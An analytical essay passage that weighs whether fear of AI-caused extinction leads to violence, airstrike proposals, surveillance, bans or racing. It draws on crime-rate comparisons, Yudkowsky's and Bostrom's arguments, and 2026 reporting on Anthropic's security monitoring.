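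The attack does not follow merely from believing that a few executives are about to kill everyone, though some critics would say it does, because killing them first looks like self-defence. The argument also assumes that violence would work, which is very doubtful. OpenAI would have carried on without Altman, and even if it hadn't, its rivals would have. The public would also have had a reason to stop listening to anyone who warned about extinction. Most pessimists also believe that murder is wrong even when it seems useful. That belief is a better safeguard than doubt about whether violence would work, because a frightened person can talk himself out of the doubt. Brennan suggests that rationalists discuss "ethical injunctions", things one shouldn't do even when there is a very good argument for them.

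### How common such violence is

The attack on Altman's home is the only one of these cases in which someone allegedly tried to kill a person out of fear that AI will cause human extinction. The Zizian killings seem to have had other motives, and the 2025 threat led to no attack. Violence over data centres or jobs is a separate matter. The activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a construction site in Amsterdam are like opponents of a polluting factory, and an attack on a data centre over electricity bills would not be evidence about people who expect superintelligence to kill them.

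One alleged attempted killing has to be compared with the number of people who fear extinction from AI. If one American adult in 20 has seriously feared it since the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023, about 13 million people have held the fear for three and a half years, which is 45 million person-years. The rate is about 22 attempted killings per billion person-years. If a third of adults have feared it, the rate is about 3 per billion.

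Opposition to abortion is a reasonable comparison, because many opponents also believe that they are watching mass killing. The National Abortion Federation, which represents American clinics, has counted 11 murders and 26 attempted murders by opponents since 1977. With roughly 100 million adults opposed to most abortions, that is about 8 murders and attempted murders per billion person-years, a very low rate in the middle of the range for AI. Opponents of abortion have also carried out many arsons and bombings. The FBI attributed more than 1,100 crimes between 1976 and 2004 to animal-rights and environmental extremists, mostly damage to property. People who fear extinction by AI have not yet committed crimes on that scale.

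The rate could be higher in the rationalist community, which is small and has produced the Zizians. Nobody knows exactly how many rationalists there are. The table gives killings per 100,000 people per year. It assumes that prosecutors are right to link the Zizians to four killings, those of the Zajkos, Lind and Maland, and counts the Zizians as rationalists even though they had broken with the community. The rate for the United States as a whole has recently been about 5 to 7.

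| Size of the rationalist community | Counting 2022–2025 | Counting 2009–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 33 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 30,000 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

The right-hand column is fairer because it starts at the founding of LessWrong, whereas starting in the year of the first killing guarantees a high rate. By that count, rationalists appear to commit murder at about the same rate as other Americans, or a lower one. But most rationalists are well-educated professionals, a group that commits far fewer murders than average, so a rate near the national one would still be bad. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. Murders linked to a philosophy do get more attention than others.

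All of these rates are also much less precise than they look. Four killings by one connected group are closer to one event than to four, and the attack on Altman's home is also one event. When something has happened once, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of events runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. The true rate could plausibly be as low as a fortieth of the observed rate or more than five times as high, and one more attack would double the count.

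People have used fear of extinction to justify violence over technology before. In 2011 a Mexican group injured two professors with a parcel bomb at a university near Mexico City, partly citing the danger that self-copying nanomachines would consume all life on Earth. Few people shared that fear and it soon faded, but fear of AI may not. Large numbers of people have feared extinction from AI for less than four years, and for most of that time AI agents had not attacked anyone. The small number of cases of violence over AI so far is therefore weak evidence of what a more frightened public would do.

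## Harm through policy and through the labels themselves

A government can do far more damage than a man with a firebomb, and its officials can be persuaded to do it without joining a cult. If they multiply the loss of all humanity by even a small probability, the result can seem to outweigh anyone's rights.

### From a small probability to a grave harm

Suppose a government thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a secret data centre abroad will produce an AI that kills everyone. It could destroy the building with missiles, but the strike would kill 1,000 people and carry a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 100 million. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives

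expected deaths avoided = 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million

expected deaths caused = 1,000 + 0.01 × 100 million ≈ 1 million

On these figures, the strike saves about seven million lives on balance, although the government is 99.9% sure that the data centre would not have ended the world.

The result becomes much more extreme if the government also counts people who don't exist yet. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave 10^16, or ten million billion, as a conservative estimate of the future lives at stake. With that number in place of eight billion, the expected gain rises to ten trillion lives, enough to justify a war certain to kill half of everyone alive. By the same arithmetic, the American president should destroy Germany in a scenario imagined by Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who is himself worried about AI. In it, the CIA tells the president that a madman somewhere in Germany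 is building a doomsday weapon, with one chance in a million of success.

Many philosophers reply that people have rights that nobody may violate merely to produce a better overall outcome. Toby Ord, who puts the risk from AI at 10%, warned in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that people who think something immensely important is at stake feel licensed to do whatever it takes and must resist that temptation. But few philosophers treat these rights as absolute. Many accept that killing one innocent person could be right if it were the only way to save a million, and preventing extinction is the most obvious candidate for an exception. These rights therefore protect people best when the danger is improbable or when killing someone might not avert it.

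Another reply is that the inputs are guesses. In the example, the strike saves more people than it kills only if the chance of extinction is above about one in 8,000. Even if the original estimate is right, the strike kills more people than it saves if it has only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the disaster, perhaps because another country builds the same AI a year later. The danger of a mistake also grows with the number of governments doing the calculation. If ten governments each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to strike, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016.

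Doubts of this size make no difference once a calculation includes 10^16 future lives, which is a good reason to distrust any plan that depends on such a calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusts these calculations too, and in 2007 he coined the name "Pascal's mugging" for arguments that use a tiny chance of an enormous loss to justify almost anything. The danger in his own case for drastic action is overconfidence, because he relies on a near certainty of catastrophe rather than a tiny probability.

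Governments also have a poor record of reasoning in emergencies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice-President Dick Cheney said that America had to respond to a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty. Similar reasoning helped make the case for invading Iraq, where well over 100,000 civilians died and inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Fear of overpopulation also led to harmful policies. During India's state of emergency in the 1970s, officials sterilised about eight million people in a single year, many of them under pressure or by force. These cases are well known because they went badly, and coercion can be right in a real emergency, as with Britain's rationing and conscription in the Second World War. But in both Iraq and India, officials treated an uncertain forecast as settled, and other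 people suffered as a result.

### Yudkowsky's airstrike

The best-known proposal to use force against AI appeared in March 2023, when *Time* published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his plan, governments would shut down the big computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and lower the limit on computing power as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

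Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his remedy might cause. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing his *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, pointed out that his proposal included attacking countries that had never signed anything, which goes well beyond an ordinary treaty.

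Yudkowsky soon conceded that point, and called such an alliance extraordinary. He denied that he had proposed using nuclear weapons first, and said he meant the risk that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after a conventional strike on its data centre. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, because he thought Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons by 1990. That example may count against him, since the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and secret weapons programme. A country that lost a data centre might likewise rebuild it underground.

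Émile Torres, the critic and former transhumanist, thinks the problem goes deeper than any one proposal. In essays from 2021, Torres argued that people who regard extinction as incomparably worse than any other disaster have a ready excuse for atrocities, much as earlier utopians did. Torres has also publicised a 2023 Twitter exchange in which someone asked Yudkowsky how many people may die to prevent superintelligence. In a post he later deleted, Yudkowsky answered that enough people should survive to form a viable breeding population. His answer shows how little his reasoning limits the number of deaths he would accept when the alternative is extinction, though it doesn't show that he wants anyone to die.

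Yudkowsky gave his fullest reply on 13 April 2026, three days after the attack on Sam Altman's home. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he distinguishes lawful force from private violence on the grounds that people can better foresee and avoid lawful force. Someone who knows the tax rules can pay and stay out of prison, but nobody can take precautions against every angry stranger. He also argues that private violence couldn't work, because a ban has to cover every country and stopping 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, rather than save 5% of humanity.

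This is a good answer to people who say that fear of extinction logically leads to firebombs, but only a partial answer to Torres, who also worries about what governments might do. An airstrike that a treaty announces in advance is foreseeable, but the night cleaner at the data centre has no say in whether her government builds it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that states often use force capriciously and that people can't always learn the rules. Yudkowsky's distinction works best for a ban that courts enforce against companies at home, and much less well for missiles fired at a country that rejected the ban.

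### Surveillance and a treaty

In 2019 Bostrom considered what governments would have to do if somebody discovered an easy way for one person to destroy a city. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use it, there would be thousands of them. Deterrence fails against people who don't care whether they are caught, so he thought governments might need to stop every attempt in advance. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI would watch the footage and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could send the police.

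The name is ironic, and Bostrom said plainly that such a system could help despots and enforce conformity. He did not judge whether the benefits outweighed the dangers. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, fairly complained that critics often miss the condition in his argument. Bostrom argued that mass surveillance would be necessary if a technology like this existed, not that it is necessary now. But Bostrom also wrote that the possibility gives a reason to build these powers, and asked whether governments could safely wait until the danger was clear. A frightened official could easily forget that the case for surveillance was conditional.

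Surveillance already needs fewer people than it used to. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran had used its AI models for surveillance. In Mali, a single consultant built a system for the security services. None of this was meant to prevent extinction, which is a reason to expect that governments given surveillance powers for that purpose would use them for others too.

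A ban on superintelligence would need much less surveillance than Bostrom's collar, at least at first. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors could watch data centres rather than people. Yudkowsky compares this to nuclear non-proliferation, which slowed the spread of the bomb without a world dictatorship. That suggests a ban could avoid tyranny, but it gives less reason to think a ban would succeed. Four countries outside the treaty now have nuclear weapons, and on Yudkowsky's view even one superintelligence would be too many.

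He also says that a ban would require very little of ordinary people, since they weren't planning to build data centres costing billions of dollars. But the draft treaty from the research institute he co-founded would also restrict much smaller projects. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's order. Clusters of more than 16 top-end chips from 2023, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars, would have to move to monitored sites, and this would affect many universities and ordinary businesses. Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as guesses that need more study.

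The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let people do more with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how inspectors could check compliance, says it might also be desirable to prohibit work that would help people evade inspection, such as methods for training a model across many scattered computers. It leaves open which research to forbid. American law has restricted some ideas about nuclear weapons since 1946, but AI research is far more widespread and much of it has harmless uses. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and ever more researchers, and a ban that began with inspecting buildings could move some way towards monitoring individuals, as Bostrom's collar would.

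Politicians have begun to take up the idea of banning superintelligence. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers presented a bill that would ban it permanently and create a federal department to police the industry. The same day, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, by the campaigner Miotti (2026), urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. World leaders at the United Nations that week called for pacing and coordination to rein in the AI race. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response, welcomed these calls but asked for practical solutions.

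These proposals go through legislatures and diplomacy, where opponents can amend or defeat them, so they fit poorly with the fear that fanatics will seize power. They could still do harm. A permanent ban is hard to reverse if the danger turns out to be small. A temporary ban with a renewal date would at least force governments to look at the evidence again.

### Racing to build it first

Fear of AI has already helped create the companies now racing to build it. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May he told Elon Musk in an email, later disclosed in court, that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December.

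Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had a similar beginning. Its co-founder Shane Legg said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, in March 2023, and later that month signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. In July he said that he would pause if he could but didn't think a pause was realistic. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the development of human-level AI, by getting people interested in it. The remark was partly a tease, but Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind's founders meet their first big investor.

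A cautious company can make the outcome safer by joining a race, but only under fairly narrow conditions. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the cautious company wins and 20% if a rival does. If it stays out, the risk is 20%. If it enters and has one chance in three of winning, the risk falls to

1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 20% ≈ 17%

But its entry may also make everyone hurry. If that adds five percentage points to the risk no matter who wins, the total is about 22%, and the company has made things worse. These numbers are invented, but the founders' argument always depends on such a comparison, and each founder is obviously tempted to think that his company is the cautious one.

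The physicists who built the atomic bomb made a similar bet. Many joined because they feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany never came close. When this became clear in late 1944, only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project on grounds of conscience.

Competition now makes it hard for any one company to stop. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported in November that Meta's chief had warned that superintelligence was arriving, and that a congresswoman had asked how many more such warnings regulators needed. Rep. Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Anthropic to ask whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had guardrails to prevent further security incidents. He complained that the company's previous answer had not addressed this.

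The hope that AI will save lives can drive people to build it, by the same arithmetic that leads people who fear AI to try to stop it. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will cost lives, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". In the LessWrong discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a commenter said that anyone who thinks only a superintelligence can cure ageing would regard a 30-year ban as the mass manslaughter of between 1.9 and 3.8 billion people. About 60 million people die each year, so even the lower figure assumes that a superintelligence would arrive at once and prevent nearly every death in the world. Someone who accepted that figure could justify overriding almost any safety rule. The objections about rights and shaky estimates apply to this calculation as well as to the airstrike.

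### What a label can do

Critics who call a group a cult may help make it behave like one. Sociologists of the 1950s and 1960s, including Edwin Lemert and Howard Becker, argued that treating people as deviant can push them into further deviance. Employers and friends avoid someone with a bad reputation, so that person spends more time with others in the same position. The group grows more hostile to outsiders and commits new offences, which seem to confirm the label and bring harsher treatment. Stanley Cohen used this idea to explain how police and press attention worsened the conflict between Mods and Rockers.

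The best evidence on the effects of labelling comes from juvenile crime. In 2010 Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed 29 controlled trials with more than 7,000 young offenders, comparing those who were prosecuted with those who were released or sent to other programmes. Prosecution did not reduce later offending and, if anything, seemed to increase it slightly. A court record has much more serious consequences for a teenager than an insult, so calling a well-paid engineer a cultist probably has a smaller effect.

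Scholars of religion concluded that the word "cult" had made it harder for officials at Waco to understand the people inside the building. Catherine Wessinger argued that the word dehumanises members by implying that they are brainwashed and have no real beliefs. James Tabor, one of the two Bible scholars who tried to help end the siege, wrote with Eugene Gallagher that the word had led officials to treat David Koresh's theology as a con man's cover. Some FBI agents called his sermons "Bible babble". Nancy Ammerman, a sociologist whom the government asked to review the case, criticised officials for relying on anti-cult activists and paying too little attention to experts on religion.

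The label can't explain everything that went wrong. The FBI's own behavioural experts had warned that tactical pressure could end in deaths, and commanders went ahead anyway. The abuse of girls that critics described was also real. A warning can also protect people. Someone thinking of moving in with the Zizians in 2020 would have been better off if they had read that the group was a cult. But a warning helps most when it describes particular conduct, such as cutting members off from their friends. Calling everyone who fears AI a cult member gives no such help, and it may leave people in a bad group with fewer outsiders willing to talk to them.

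Telling frightened people that their beliefs require violence is riskier still, because an unstable person could take it as advice, whatever the speaker intends. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky says that some supporters of faster AI development goaded his side to attack, both before and after the attempt on Altman, because violence would discredit it. He concedes that only a few do this. He is guessing at their motives, and some may only want to show that pessimists don't believe what they say.

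### Whether "doomers" have become folk devils

Some powerful people say that those who fear AI threaten society. In an interview reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023), Andreessen placed the movement against AI in a line of mass hysterias that included the Salem witch trials and the rise of Nazism. Peter Thiel described Yudkowsky as a possible type of the Antichrist. These descriptions are extremely hostile, but they come mostly from technology investors. The wider public shows little sign of hating people who fear extinction, and a group that includes Turing Award winners and gets bills introduced in Congress has far more power than the youths in Cohen's study.

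Reports in September 2026 suggested a more concrete harm. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) and Krištopaitytė's *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (2026) both drew on Daniel Boguslaw's investigation in The American Prospect. His main evidence was a job advertisement and a podcast interview with Anthropic's security managers. The advertisement, for an intelligence specialist, listed "activism" among global threats to track, alongside terrorism and crime. In the interview, one manager said an outside alert service had given an hour's notice that a protest would start early, so that staff could take an executive in by another entrance. Another said the goal was to become "predictive and preventative".

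Boguslaw also cites earlier newspaper reports that Anthropic follows "persons of interest" over time and refers some to the police. In one case, Anthropic reported a man who had told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The company then declined to show officers the messages. The man said he had been joking. Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's questions.

The evidence supports the claim that Anthropic monitors protests and possible threats, and that it has put activism on a list where lawful activism doesn't belong. It doesn't show that the company was building a special system to predict crimes by peaceful campaigners. "Pre-crime" is the reporter's description, and the headlines were more definite than the evidence. A company has good reason to watch for threats after someone firebombed a rival's chief executive. But if its security staff can't tell a protester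 from an attacker, people may hesitate to join a lawful march, and the staff may report many people to the police who never meant any harm.

The activists may not fear extinction, since people also oppose AI companies over jobs, art and electricity. Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so Anthropic could hardly treat that belief as deviant. The case is therefore better evidence of suspicion towards opponents of the industry than of a panic about doomers.

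### The cost of each mistake

Governments have to act before they know whether the danger is real, and they can be wrong either way. They can lift a ban later but can't reverse an extinction, which is a reason to take more care over a warning that might be true. But emergency powers often outlast the emergency, and deaths in a war over a data centre would also be irreversible. Governments can also respond to a warning in more or less drastic ways. Missile strikes would do great harm even if the danger were real, whereas independent testing of AI models and legal protection for whistleblowers would be a small burden if it proved imaginary.

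| | Warning heeded | Warning dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat real** | Medical and economic benefits arrive late, governments gain power over computing and research, and enforcement could start a war, but humanity has a better chance of surviving | Possibly everyone's death, or the permanent loss of human control |
| **Threat unreal** | People die for want of treatments that AI would have found sooner, researchers lose freedom, and a war could start over a harmless data centre | No loss from extinction, but AI's other harms continue, and people who gave an honest warning may lose their jobs or reputations |
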